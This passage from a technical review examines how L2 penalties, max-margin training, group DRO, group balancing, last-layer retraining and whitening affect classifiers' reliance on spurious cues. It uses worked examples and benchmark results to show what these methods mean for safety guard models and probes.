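The principal directions give the same result. One is almost entirely the cue and has a variance of 25.65, while the other is almost entirely the core feature and has a variance of 0.35. With squared loss, a penalty of strength τ multiplies the unpenalised weight along direction j by λⱼ / (λⱼ + τ), where λⱼ is the variance along that direction. At τ = 1, it keeps 96% of the weight along the cue's direction but only 26% along the core feature's.

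The outcome depends on the cue's scale. If the cue takes the values ±γ instead of ±5 and still agrees with the label in 90% of examples, a strong enough penalty reverses the classifier's predictions on the conflict group only if γ is above 1.12. If the cue and the core feature have the same scale, the classifier gets the conflict group right at every τ. If the core feature is 5y and the cue is ±1, the penalty favours the core feature.

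The choice of loss changes the numbers but not the pattern. With the logistic loss that developers normally use for probes, the verdict on the conflict group reverses at a τ of about 0.038. The cue's reliability in training matters too. If the cue agrees with the label in every training example, even the smallest penalty gives weights close to 1/26 for the core feature and 5/26 for the cue, so the cue supplies 25/26 of the score. WildGuardMix comes close to this for refusals, since none of its refusals of harmful prompts is labelled harmful.

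### When the best predictor uses the cue

In the worked example, an ordinary random test split would reveal the damage. Overall accuracy falls from 100% to 90% at τ = 9/19, so a developer who tuned τ on held-out data would choose a smaller value. This safeguard depends on the core feature predicting the label perfectly, which the measurable features of a prompt rarely do.

Suppose that the core feature is y plus random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. Without a penalty, the equations become

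2 w_c + 4 w_s = 1  and  4 w_c + 25 w_s = 4

with the solution w_c = 9/34 and w_s = 4/34. The best linear predictor now uses the cue, because the cue supplies information that the noisy core feature lacks. The table compares it with a classifier that uses only the core feature:

| Classifier | Average accuracy | Conflict-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core feature only | 84% | 84% |
| Core feature and cue, τ = 0 | 91% | 11% |
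| Core feature and cue, τ = 1 | 90% | 0.1% |

On held-out data from the same source, the classifier with the cue would score seven percentage points higher than the one without it. A larger training set wouldn't help, since these weights are already the optimum for unlimited data. Regularisation doesn't help either, because the problem is the optimum itself, and in this example every positive τ lowers conflict-group accuracy further.

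Squared loss exaggerates the problem. With unpenalised logistic loss, the best predictor is 93% accurate on average and 46% accurate on the conflict group, which is still a large drop from 84%.

A recent result about tabular data concerns the same situation. Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues (2026), in *Entangled by Design*, studied in-context learners, which take labelled rows of a table as input and predict the label of a new row without changing their own weights. They prove that one kind relies on a cue at every penalty strength and that more examples do not remove this reliance. The proof covers learners that perform ridge regression, which is linear regression with an L2 penalty. It assumes that the core feature C and the cue S each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated, and that a hidden factor affects both the cue and the outcome. If the cue appears in the data at scale α, the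 weights are

w_C = ρ_C / (1 + λ)  and  w_S = αρ_S / (α² + λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty, and ρ_C and ρ_S are the covariances of the core feature and the cue with the outcome.

The algebra is correct, but the claim of impossibility is less striking than it sounds. Even without a penalty, the cue has a nonzero weight, ρ_S / α, because it carries information about the outcome that the core feature lacks. An L2 penalty can shrink this weight but never sets it to zero. The formulas are more useful for showing the effect of scale. The cue contributes ρ_S α² / (α² + λ) to the prediction for each unit of S, while the core feature contributes ρ_C / (1 + λ) for each unit of C. A penalty therefore increases the cue's relative contribution if α is above 1, leaves it unchanged if α equals 1, and reduces it if α is below 1.

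The proof doesn't cover TabPFN, a pretrained transformer for tables that Vlontzos and colleagues also tested. In simulations, TabPFN's sensitivity to the cue relative to the core feature closely followed ρ_S / ρ_C, with a correlation of 0.979. The only test on real measurements used gene-expression data, and the team had added the misleading relation between cue and outcome themselves. These tests suggest that TabPFN has a similar tendency, but they don't support the claim that no penalty could prevent it.

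### Coincidences in a small sample

A penalty does help when a feature predicts the label only by chance, as in the earlier example of 200 training prompts in which all five that mention gardens are harmful. Suppose that half of the 200 are harmful and that a core feature, which is +1 or −1, agrees with the label in 75% of them. It is +1 in four of the gardening prompts and −1 in the fifth. A second feature, g, is 1 if a prompt mentions gardens and 0 otherwise. Minimising squared loss without a constant term gives these weights:

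| τ | Core weight | Garden weight | Score of a harmless gardening prompt with core feature −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.489 | 0.706 | +0.217 (wrongly flagged) |
| 0.1 | 0.453 | 0.146 | −0.307 (correctly passed) |

The penalty cuts the core weight by 7% and the garden weight by 79%. The average of g² is 5/200 = 0.025, because 195 of the 200 prompts do not mention gardens. A large garden weight therefore reduces the average loss only slightly, but adds as much to the penalty as an equally large core weight.

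The same reasoning applies to many features at once. In linear regression with noisy labels, the sampling error in the weights along direction j has variance σ² / (nλⱼ), where σ² is the variance of the label noise, n is the number of examples, and λⱼ is the variance of the features along that direction. The errors are largest in the directions where the features vary least, and the penalty also shrinks the weights most in those directions.

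But the penalty does not depend on whether the garden feature is a coincidence. If the five prompts had named a nerve agent instead, g would have been a core feature, and the penalty would have reduced its weight by the same 79%. The penalty can therefore reduce the weights of rare but informative signs of danger as well as those of coincidences.

### Choosing the penalty on held-out data

A penalty strong enough to suppress coincidences may also increase reliance on a cue that runs through the whole dataset. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves this trade-off for ridge regression. The proof assumes Gaussian data and a label that is a linear function of the core features plus noise. The cue features correlate with the core features but add no further information about the label.

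One way to measure reliance on the cue is to replace the core part of each input with the core part of an unrelated example, keep the cue, and compute the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the cue has a covariance of zero, because its output is now unrelated to that label.

Without a penalty, average reliance on the cue is zero. As the penalty strength λ grows from zero, error on test data from the same source as the training data falls at first, because the penalty suppresses noise, while reliance on the cue rises. Bombari and Mondelli show that, with enough examples per feature and uncorrelated core features of equal variance, the λ with the lowest test error lies in a range where reliance is positive and still rising. A developer who tunes the penalty on data from the same source therefore gets a model that uses the cue. The theorem doesn't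 imply that the model uses the cue heavily, and the best λ usually shrinks as the sample grows.

In one analysis, a model relies more on a spurious cue when the cue correlates closely with the core features and when the cue's variance is concentrated in a few directions. An experiment with photographs of boats and trucks supports the second effect. At a fixed penalty, spreading the background's variance more evenly over its directions reduced the model's reliance on the background.

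Their measure falls back towards zero when λ becomes very large, because the penalty shrinks the model's whole output. A classifier doesn't recover when this happens, because its decision depends only on the sign of the score. In the two-feature example, the same measure equals 4w_s. It rises from 0 at τ = 0 to 0.5 at τ = 3, then falls to 0.13 at τ = 100, but the classifier still gets the entire conflict group wrong at τ = 100.

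### Max-margin classifiers

Removing the penalty doesn't remove the preference for small weights. Suppose that some linear rule classifies every training example correctly, which is often possible for a probe with thousands of activations as features. As τ approaches zero, the direction of the weights under logistic loss approaches that of the max-margin classifier:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every training example i

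The left side of the constraint is an example's margin. Gradient descent without a penalty also approaches the max-margin direction if it runs long enough. Holstege and colleagues' identity also applies here, so among rules that fit the training data, the max-margin classifier favours those that use directions of large variance.

In the two-feature example, this causes no harm. The constraints are w_c + 5w_s ≥ 1 and w_c − 5w_s ≥ 1. Adding them gives w_c ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0), which ignores the cue. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur start from this observation in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) and ask why classifiers trained on real data use a cue even when the core feature determines the label perfectly.

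Their explanation is that real core features become harder to fit as the number of examples grows. They trained max-margin classifiers on handwritten digits and found that the norm of the weights (their overall size, ‖w‖) increased with the number of training images, perhaps because larger samples include more unusual ones. If a classifier uses the cue for the large group in which cue and label agree, its core weights have to do the full work only for the small conflict group. Let w_all be the smallest core weights that fit all the examples and w_min the smallest that fit the conflict group alone. For a cue with values ±1, the theorem bounds the cue's weight by

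1 − 2√r ≤ w_s ≤ 1/r − 1, where r = ‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖

If r is 0.04, the cue's weight is at least 0.6. Reversing the cue then lowers an example's margin by at least 1.2, which is enough to turn a correct verdict with a margin of 1 into an error. If r is close to 1, the upper bound forces the cue's weight towards zero.

Nagarajan and colleagues assume that the core features have the same distribution in training and testing, that they are independent of the cue among examples with the same label, and that the model receives the cue and core features as separate inputs. They deliberately make the task easy to rule out the explanation that a model failed because the core features were noisy or hard to separate from the cue.

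They also show that the cue can persist because training is slow. The first step of gradient descent from zero moves the weights in proportion to the average of y times each feature. In the two-feature example that average is (1, 4), so the cue's weight at first grows four times as fast as the core weight. Later steps correct this, but the corrections get smaller as the loss falls. The ratio of the cue's contribution to the core feature's shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the training time, so halving its value at t = 1,000 takes until t = 1,000,000. Early stopping, another form of regularisation, can therefore preserve a cue that longer training would have removed.

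To isolate this effect, Nagarajan and colleagues built an image dataset in which a cue agreed with the label half the time, then duplicated the agreeing examples until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplicating examples does not change which classifier has the maximum margin, but neural networks trained on the duplicated data still relied more on the cue.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, consider a setting closer to the two-feature example. The core feature equals the label, the cue is 10 times a value that agrees with the label in 90% of training examples, and the remaining features are random noise. With 300 features and 1,000 training examples, a linear classifier reached 100% accuracy in training. On new examples, it was right about 90% of the time where cue and label agreed and about 30%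 in the conflict group, where they disagreed. The classifier had used the cue for most of the training data and the noise features to fit the exceptions.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin classifier depends more on the cue than on the perfect core feature if the conflict group is small enough, there are enough noise features and B is large enough. The result can hold even when the model has fewer weights than training examples. They also report that this reliance persists with an L2 penalty. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so it can't be used to check whether a particular dataset meets its conditions.

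### Large models that memorise exceptions

A model is overparameterised if it has more than enough capacity to fit every training example. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) examines such models after reweighting the loss so that every group counts equally. In the two-feature example, reweighting would solve the problem completely because it removes the correlation between cue and label, so the best cue weight is zero at every τ.

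It did not work for large networks. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which hair colour correlates with gender, the smallest network had a worst-group error of 25.6%. The error rose above 60% for networks large enough to fit all the training data, although their average error improved. Those networks classified every conflict example in the training set correctly but failed on new ones.

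Sagawa and colleagues explain this with a linear model that has a noisy core feature, a nearly noiseless cue and N pure noise features. When N is large, each training example has an almost unique pattern of noise. The model can memorise an example by putting weight along its pattern, which corrects the prediction on that example and barely affects any other. If the model uses the cue and memorises the conflict examples, its squared weights grow with the number of conflict examples. If it instead uses the core feature and memorises the examples that noise has pushed to the wrong side, its squared weights grow with the size of the whole training set. Using the cue therefore requires smaller weights when conflict examples are rare.

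Under these conditions, the max-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise features, a model trained on the reweighted loss has an error below one quarter. But the theorem requires extreme data. At most one training example in 2,001 may be a conflict example, and there must be at least 100 conflict examples, so the training set must have at least 200,100 examples. In the paper's simulations, the effect appeared under much milder conditions, with conflict examples making up 10% of 3,000 examples.

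Reweighting fails in the large model because it doesn't change which classifier has the maximum margin. Every example's constraint still has to hold, however heavily that example is weighted in the loss. A substantial penalty can restore the benefit of reweighting, since memorising takes large weights and a penalised model may leave some of the heavily weighted conflict examples unfitted. Using the core feature then reduces the loss more. Sagawa and colleagues found that a stronger penalty lowered worst-group error in large reweighted models. With ordinary training, worst-group error was high at every model size.

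This is consistent with Bombari and Mondelli, who study the ordinary average loss, where conflict examples already have little influence. They also show that a large model trained without a penalty can behave as if it had one. Their example is a two-layer model with a fixed random first layer and far more weights than training examples. Even with the penalty set to zero, its predictions approach those of ridge regression with a positive λ. In experiments, a two-layer neural network with almost no penalty also relied substantially on the spurious cue.

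### From linear models to guard models

The theory fits probes best because a probe is linear, the language model's activations stay fixed while the probe trains, and developers often use exactly the penalised logistic loss in the identity. But activations need not follow a Gaussian distribution, and harmful intent need not lie along one direction. Labels also do not always depend only on core features. If raters misjudge a dialect, as in the tweet collections that Sap and colleagues studied, the dialect influences the label, and a classifier with perfect core features would still learn from mistaken labels.

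Fine-tuning a guard model changes the activations as well as the final-layer weights. The variances λⱼ therefore shift during training, and the penalty for using each feature is not fixed. A network can also enlarge a feature in one layer and use a smaller weight for it in the next, so the size of the weights across layers is only loosely related to how much the verdict depends on a cue. The max-margin results describe training that starts from small weights and continues indefinitely, or the exact minimum of a penalised loss, whereas fine-tuning usually starts from pretrained weights and ends after a few passes through the data.

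Nagarajan and colleagues expect many other kinds of failure in deep networks on complicated tasks. None of these theorems determines whether a given penalty will raise or lower a fine-tuned guard's accuracy on its conflict group. Even in the linear examples, the effect depended on the cue's scale, the noise in the core feature and how training weighted the groups.

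## What happens when the penalty is made much stronger?

In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues raised the L2 penalty on image classifiers to between 1,000 and 10,000 times its usual strength. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the worst-performing group fell. With group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss, the same penalties brought that group's accuracy to about 85%. Later work found that simpler ways of balancing the groups work about as well, and that a strong penalty is not always harmful under ordinary training.

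### Three datasets with a known cue

Sagawa and colleagues built the first dataset, Waterbirds, by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and the cue is the background. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

In CelebA, the collection of celebrity photographs, the label is blond or dark hair and the cue is gender. The third dataset, MultiNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. The label is whether the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither, and the cue is a negation word such as "never", which is especially common in contradictions.

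| Dataset | Training examples | Smallest group | Size of that group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 4,795 | Waterbirds on land | 56 (1.2%) |
| CelebA | 162,770 | Blond men | 1,387 (0.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 206,175 | Second sentence follows from the first but contains a negation | 1,521 (0.7%) |

The team fine-tuned ResNet50, a standard image network whose usual penalty is λ = 0.0001, on the images. For the sentences, it fine-tuned BERT, an early language model that uses dropout but no L2 penalty by default.

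### The group DRO objective

Group DRO computes the average loss separately for each group g, rather than over all examples, and minimises the largest of these averages:

minimise over θ: max over g of L_g(θ), where L_g(θ) = (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

The sum runs over the n_g examples in group g, ℓ is the loss on one example, and θ is the network's weights. An L2 penalty adds λ‖θ‖² to either objective. The 56 waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average loss, but when they are the worst group, their loss is the entire group DRO objective.

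Earlier versions of the method picked the worst group anew at every step, which made training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues instead give each group a weight q_g. At each step, the algorithm multiplies the sampled group's weight by exp(η · loss), where η is a small constant, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to 1. It then adjusts the network in proportion to q_g. Groups whose loss stays high therefore gain influence gradually. This adds less than 5% to training time.

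### The results

The team first trained with standard settings until the networks fitted almost every training example. It then separately tried a stronger penalty (λ = 1.0 for Waterbirds and 0.1 for CelebA) and early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

| | Waterbirds, ordinary | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, ordinary | CelebA, group DRO | MultiNLI, ordinary | MultiNLI, group DRO |
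|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

A developer who tracked only average accuracy would have missed the fall in worst-group accuracy. Under ordinary training, the strong penalty raised average accuracy on CelebA from 94.8% to 95.8% while worst-group accuracy fell. On Waterbirds, average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 95.7%, while worst-group accuracy fell by almost 39 points. Group DRO with the strong penalty kept average accuracy at 96.6% on Waterbirds and 93.5% on CelebA.

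### Why the objective matters only when the model cannot fit everything

A large network with standard settings can bring the loss on every training example close to zero. The average loss and the loss of every group are then also close to zero, so the network is nearly optimal under both objectives and group DRO has little left to correct. On CelebA, both methods memorised the training set, with at least 99.9% accuracy in every group, but reached only 41.1% test accuracy on the worst group.

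A strong penalty outweighs the benefit of memorising every exception, so some training examples remain misclassified, and the objective determines which ones. Under ordinary training with the strong penalty, the Waterbirds network correctly classified 20 of the 56 waterbirds on land (35.7%), its worst training group. The 36 errors reduced average training accuracy by only 0.75 percentage points, so an objective based on average loss can leave them uncorrected to keep the weights small.

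Group DRO prevents this trade, because errors on 36 of 56 images would make that group's loss very large. The network has to classify all four groups well, which it cannot do by relying on the background. Its worst-group training accuracy was 97.5%.

The penalty also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy within each group. In the worst CelebA group, this gap shrank from 59 points to 3 under ordinary training, but only because training accuracy fell to 40.4%. Under group DRO it shrank from 59 points to 7, with training accuracy still at 93.4%.

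The two-feature example from the previous section shows the same interaction. Group DRO minimises the larger of two squared losses, (1 − w_c − 5w_s)² where cue and label agree and (1 − w_c + 5w_s)² where they conflict, plus the penalty. Any nonzero cue weight raises the larger loss and adds to the penalty, so the solution is w_s = 0 and w_c = 1/(1 + τ). The classifier gets the conflict group right at every τ, whereas with the average loss it got the whole group wrong once τ exceeded 0.47.

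### How much of the fall was due to the penalty?

Both the penalty and the learning rate changed between the first two rows of the table. Strong penalties interacted with batch normalisation, a step that rescales the outputs of a network's layers, so Sagawa and colleagues had to lower the learning rate by a factor of 100 for Waterbirds and 10 for CelebA. The fall from 60.0% to 21.3% is therefore the effect of both changes. The comparison within each row doesn't have this problem, since ordinary training and group DRO used the same penalty and learning rate.

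A later study gives a reason to be careful about the fall. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method and kept the combination and stopping point with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. With settings chosen this way, ordinary training reached 79.7% on CelebA. The five best combinations all used a penalty of 0.1, the strength at which Sagawa and colleagues had measured 37.8%, but their learning rates were at least ten times higher. On Waterbirds, ordinary training reached 85.5% with a penalty of 0.001.

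A strong penalty with ordinary training can give a poor or fairly good result, depending on the other settings. Idrissi and colleagues needed to know the groups in the validation data to find settings that gave the better result. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training fell by an average of 15.6 points across four datasets.

### Early stopping and the language task

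To test early stopping, Sagawa and colleagues trained the image networks for one pass through the data, instead of the standard 300 for Waterbirds and 50 for CelebA. After one pass of ordinary training, the Waterbirds network correctly classified only four of the 56 waterbirds on land, even in the training set. This fits Nagarajan and colleagues' finding that a large cue gains weight first and loses it slowly. Group DRO with the same short training reached 86.0% on the test set.

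On the language task, by contrast, the team tried seven L2 penalties on BERT, from 0.01 to 10, and worst-group accuracy was similar to or lower than with no penalty. Stopping after three passes through the training data instead of 20 barely changed worst-group accuracy under ordinary training but raised it from 66.4% to 77.7% under group DRO. The form of regularisation that works can therefore differ between models, even with the same objective.

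A stronger penalty did help a newer language model. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a variant of group DRO to Llama-3.2-3B, which has about three billion weights. The task was structured prediction, where each output has several linked parts instead of one label. A stronger L2 penalty lowered the validation loss in every group at one level of the output. The gap between the best and worst groups shrank by a third, from about 0.12 to 0.08, although the paper describes the reduction as roughly half. These figures are losses rather than accuracies, and the task is not safety classification, but the result suggests that the failure on BERT does not apply to all language models.

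### Adjusting for small groups

Even with the strong penalty, group DRO overfitted the smallest group more than the others. On Waterbirds, the gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 points in the smallest group and 1.0 in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term that grows as the group gets smaller:

minimise over θ: max over g of [ L_g(θ) + C/√n_g ]

The developer has to tune the constant C. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the term is 0.27 for the group of 56 and 0.03 for the group of 3,498. The small group therefore counts as the worst even when its training loss is up to 0.23 lower than the large group's, and training continues to concentrate on it. The term would have no effect in ordinary training because it would add the same constant to the loss whatever the weights were.

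The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds and from 86.7% to 87.8% on CelebA. It lowered average accuracy on Waterbirds by 2.9 points. At C = 4 it overcorrected, improving results for the small groups but worsening them for the large ones. With a wider search over penalties, stopping times and C, group DRO reached 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) lists similar figures for group DRO, 90.6% and 89.3%.

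### What the method requires

Group DRO requires someone to identify the cue before training and give every training example a group label. The labels need not be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with whether the person was wearing lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes such as eyeglasses, which increased the number of groups from four to 64. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy in the worst of the original groups, compared with 86.7% when it was given gender and 37.8% for ordinary training at the same penalty.

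The method also needs conflict examples to learn from, and WildGuardMix has no harmful responses that contain a refusal. That group is empty, so group DRO has no loss to minimise for it and reweighting has no examples to upweight.

Tuning requires conflict examples too. Sagawa and colleagues gave Waterbirds a validation set with equal numbers of each bird on land and water, and acknowledged that tuning on a skewed set would be harder and noisier. A validation set a quarter of the training set's size, with the same skew, would contain about 14 waterbirds on land, so one more correct answer would raise that group's accuracy by about seven percentage points. Delzer and Bender (2026) compared correction methods, including group DRO, in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*. They used small image datasets whose validation sets kept the skew,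 and found that the shortage of conflict examples made choosing settings, or even choosing between trained models, unreliable.

### Balancing the groups

A developer who has group labels can instead remove the correlation from the data. Idrissi and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Reweighting draws examples so that each group appears equally often during training. Subsampling discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds.

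They also used CivilComments, a collection of online comments with toxicity labels. The cue is whether a comment mentions a group such as women, Muslims or gay people. Of the comments that do, 16.4% are toxic, compared with 7.9% of the others. A model trained on this dataset is a toxicity filter, so these results are the most relevant to safety classifiers.

Retraining only the last layer takes even less computation. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) train a network normally, then replace its last layer with a new one fitted on a small dataset with groups of equal size. They had noticed that the network often learns the core feature anyway. A Waterbirds network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy reached 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Even a network whose training set had no conflict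 examples rose from 38.4% to 94%. The earlier layers had learned the features needed to recognise the birds, but the last layer gave too much weight to the background.

The table compares worst-group accuracy in the two studies.

| Method | Study | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
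| Reweighting groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% |
| Subsampling groups | Idrissi and colleagues | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% |
| Group DRO | Idrissi and colleagues | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% |
| Ordinary training | Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Retraining the last layer | Kirichenko and colleagues | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |

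Group DRO has a clear advantage only on MultiNLI. Idrissi and colleagues suspect this is because the cue there is mild. Negation words occur in only about 7% of the training pairs, so most of the data that subsampling throws away was useful. On CivilComments, retraining the last layer helped the worst group but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 87.2%.

The methods differ in how much they depend on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only the weakest penalty and no early stopping, average worst-group accuracy over the four datasets fell by 12.0 points for reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for subsampling. A large network can still memorise reweighted examples, whereas subsampling removes most of the examples that support the cue, so using the cue reduces the training loss much less.

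### Limits of retraining the last layer

Most of the benefit of last-layer retraining seems to come from the balance of the data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the balance of the training and retraining sets, and gave ordinary training the same total amount of data. Retraining helped substantially only when the retraining set was better balanced than the original training set.

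Hill and colleagues' measurements did not support their initial expectation that the max-margin classifier would explain the improvement. After ten times the usual number of steps, the new last layer had still not reached the max-margin direction, so the max-margin theorems may describe a limit that training in practice doesn't get near.

The L1 penalty on the new layer may also matter. Kirichenko and colleagues included one because the balanced set is small relative to the number of features, and they averaged ten fits on different balanced subsets. *SAGE* (2026) reports a single fit without the penalty, which reached only 62.8% on CelebA. That experiment can't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of averaging.

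Balanced groups help little if the conflict examples seen in use differ from those in training. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), a version of last-layer retraining fell from 80.7% to 50.3% on CelebA after such a shift within the smallest group, though it lost only one point on Waterbirds. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) reports that on medical data the method can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious cues.

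### Penalties on guard models and probes

No published experiment seems to have varied the penalty or stopping time of a guard model or probe and measured worst-group accuracy, although one may exist in an appendix. The search by Idrissi and colleagues on CivilComments provides some indirect evidence about toxicity filters. It tried penalties up to 1, but the five best combinations for ordinary training used 0.0001 or 0.001, so stronger penalties evidently offered no advantage there. With reweighting, the best combinations used somewhat stronger penalties, 0.001 or 0.01.

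*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) contains the nearest test for probes. Each probe's L2 penalty was chosen from four candidate strengths by three-fold cross-validation on the training set, using AUROC as the score. The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.998 at every model size, and probes without an L2 penalty did about as well. The paper concludes that the deception signal is robust to the choice of regularisation.

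That conclusion holds for the overall ranking, but a cue present throughout the dataset would produce the same pattern. The comparison probe was also regularised, because it used only a limited number of principal directions, which restricts how closely a probe can fit its data.

The experiments on last-layer retraining apply most directly to probes, which are also linear classifiers on fixed activations. A developer with a few hundred conflict examples could fit a probe on balanced groups in minutes and compare penalties by worst-group accuracy. The BERT experiment is more relevant to guard models, whose fine-tuning usually stops early already. When BERT was trained on MultiNLI with the average loss and early stopping, its worst-group accuracy was 66%.

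## Can regularisation help when nobody knows what the cue is?

Group DRO, balanced sampling and last-layer retraining all require someone to name the cue and find examples that contradict it. Other methods don't need the cue to be labelled, but each assumes some general difference between spurious cues and core features, for instance that cues vary more widely or appear in short bursts. Some of these methods have raised worst-group accuracy by more than ten percentage points on standard benchmarks. They are less reliable when the core feature predicts the label imperfectly, because the cue then carries real information about the training labels.

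| Method | Assumption about a spurious cue | Data in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | It lies along directions in which the activations vary widely | Photographs, sentence pairs |
| Penalties on confident outputs | It gives some examples much more confident scores than others | Photographs, online comments labelled for toxicity |
| Evidence-consistency penalty | It causes brief spikes in the score | Conversations about biological and chemical weapons, other high-stakes conversations |
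| Low-rank correction | It causes errors that cluster in a few directions | Photographs, sentence pairs, toxicity labels, medical data |
| Subspace selection | A language model can recognise it as peculiar to the training source | Honest and deceptive answers by a language model |

### Whitening

Whitening rescales the data so that every direction has a variance of 1, which removes the L2 penalty's preference for directions of large variance. With the rescaled positions zᵢ and the matching weights v, the loss that Holstege and colleagues minimise becomes

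(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ v·zᵢ)) + τ‖v‖²

In the two-feature example with squared loss, the weights on the original features are

(w_c, w_s) = (1, 0) / (1 + τ)

The penalty shrinks the core weight and the cue's weight stays at zero, so the classifier gets the conflict group right at every τ, as it did with group DRO.

Whitening does not stop the classifier from relying on the cue when the core feature is noisy. If the core feature in the example has noise of variance 1, the weights after whitening are (9/34, 4/34) / (1 + τ). Their ratio is the same at every τ, so accuracy on the conflict group stays at 11%. That is better than the 0.1% at τ = 1 without whitening, but the classifier still relies on the cue as much as the best linear predictor does.

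A theorem by Holstege and colleagues gives the same picture for max-margin classifiers. It covers data with more noise features than training examples, in which the core feature and the cue both have noise of variance σ². As the dataset grows, the core weight and the cue's weight multiplied by its scale approach

(ζ − ρ²) / (ζ² − ρ²)  and  ρσ² / (ζ² − ρ²), where ζ = 1 + σ²

Here ρ measures how closely the cue follows the label in training. With ρ = 0.8 and σ = 0.1, the values in the paper's simulations, the limits are 0.97 for the core feature and 0.02 for the cue. With σ = 1, the limits would be 0.40 and 0.24, so the cue would contribute more than half as much as the core feature.

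In practice, whitening can also amplify noise. It divides by the square root of each estimated variance, and when there are about as many features as examples, some of these estimates are close to zero by chance, which inflates directions that contain only noise. In simulations with 1,000 examples, plain whitening performed poorly with about 1,000 noise features.

The usual remedy is shrinkage, which adjusts the estimated variances before dividing by them. The simplest version adds a constant c to each variance, which gives direction j a variance of λⱼ / (λⱼ + c) after whitening. With c = 0.1 in the two-feature example, the variance is 0.996 for the direction that is mostly the cue and 0.78 for the direction that is mostly the core feature, so a little of the original preference returns. Holstege and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator that adjusts each variance separately. On Waterbirds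 and CelebA, this estimator did better on average than plain whitening, but the differences were not statistically significant.

On Waterbirds, whitening raised a probe's worst-group accuracy by 13.5 percentage points and beat standardisation by 23.6 points. Standardisation gives each activation a variance of 1 but leaves them correlated, so variance still differs between directions. Whitening also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. The MultiNLI probe shifted to directions of lower variance, as intended, but its worst-group accuracy stayed about the same, so the assumption about the cue's variance probably did not hold there.

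Combining whitening with last-layer retraining on balanced groups improved worst-group accuracy further on Waterbirds. On the other two datasets it made no significant difference.

The team chose τ from 24 values by class-balanced accuracy on validation data that contained the cue. This measure averages the accuracy on each class and needs no cue labels, but conflict examples have little influence on it. In the validation set, 13 of the 254 waterbirds were on land and 47 of the 945 landbirds were on water. A probe that misclassified all 60 of these conflict examples would lose only about five points.

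The choice can still work on Waterbirds because the bird in the picture determines the label, so a probe that recognises birds also scores best on the validation set. When the core feature is noisy, the same criterion can select a classifier that uses the cue. In the noisy two-feature example, the classifier that uses the cue is 91% accurate on each class, compared with 84% for one that ignores it.

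None of the whitening tests described here used safety data. A developer could easily add whitening to a safety probe, but the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts might itself have a large variance. Whitening would then remove the advantage that the ordinary penalty gives this core feature. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that favouring high-variance features is sometimes desirable.

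### Penalties on confident outputs

For an example with raw score f(x) and margin m = y f(x), the logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−m)). This loss keeps falling as the margin grows, so training rewards a classifier for becoming more confident about examples it already gets right. The classifier can easily do this by relying on a cue that agrees with most labels, but this lowers the margins of the conflict group.

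Puli and colleagues propose training classifiers to have the same margin on every example. In their linear setting, where the core feature equals the label, they prove that a classifier with equal positive margins on all training examples puts no weight on the cue or the noise. Each example gives one equation for the weights, and when there are more examples than features, the only solution uses the core feature alone. A max-margin classifier only has to keep every margin above a minimum, so it can still put weight on the cue.

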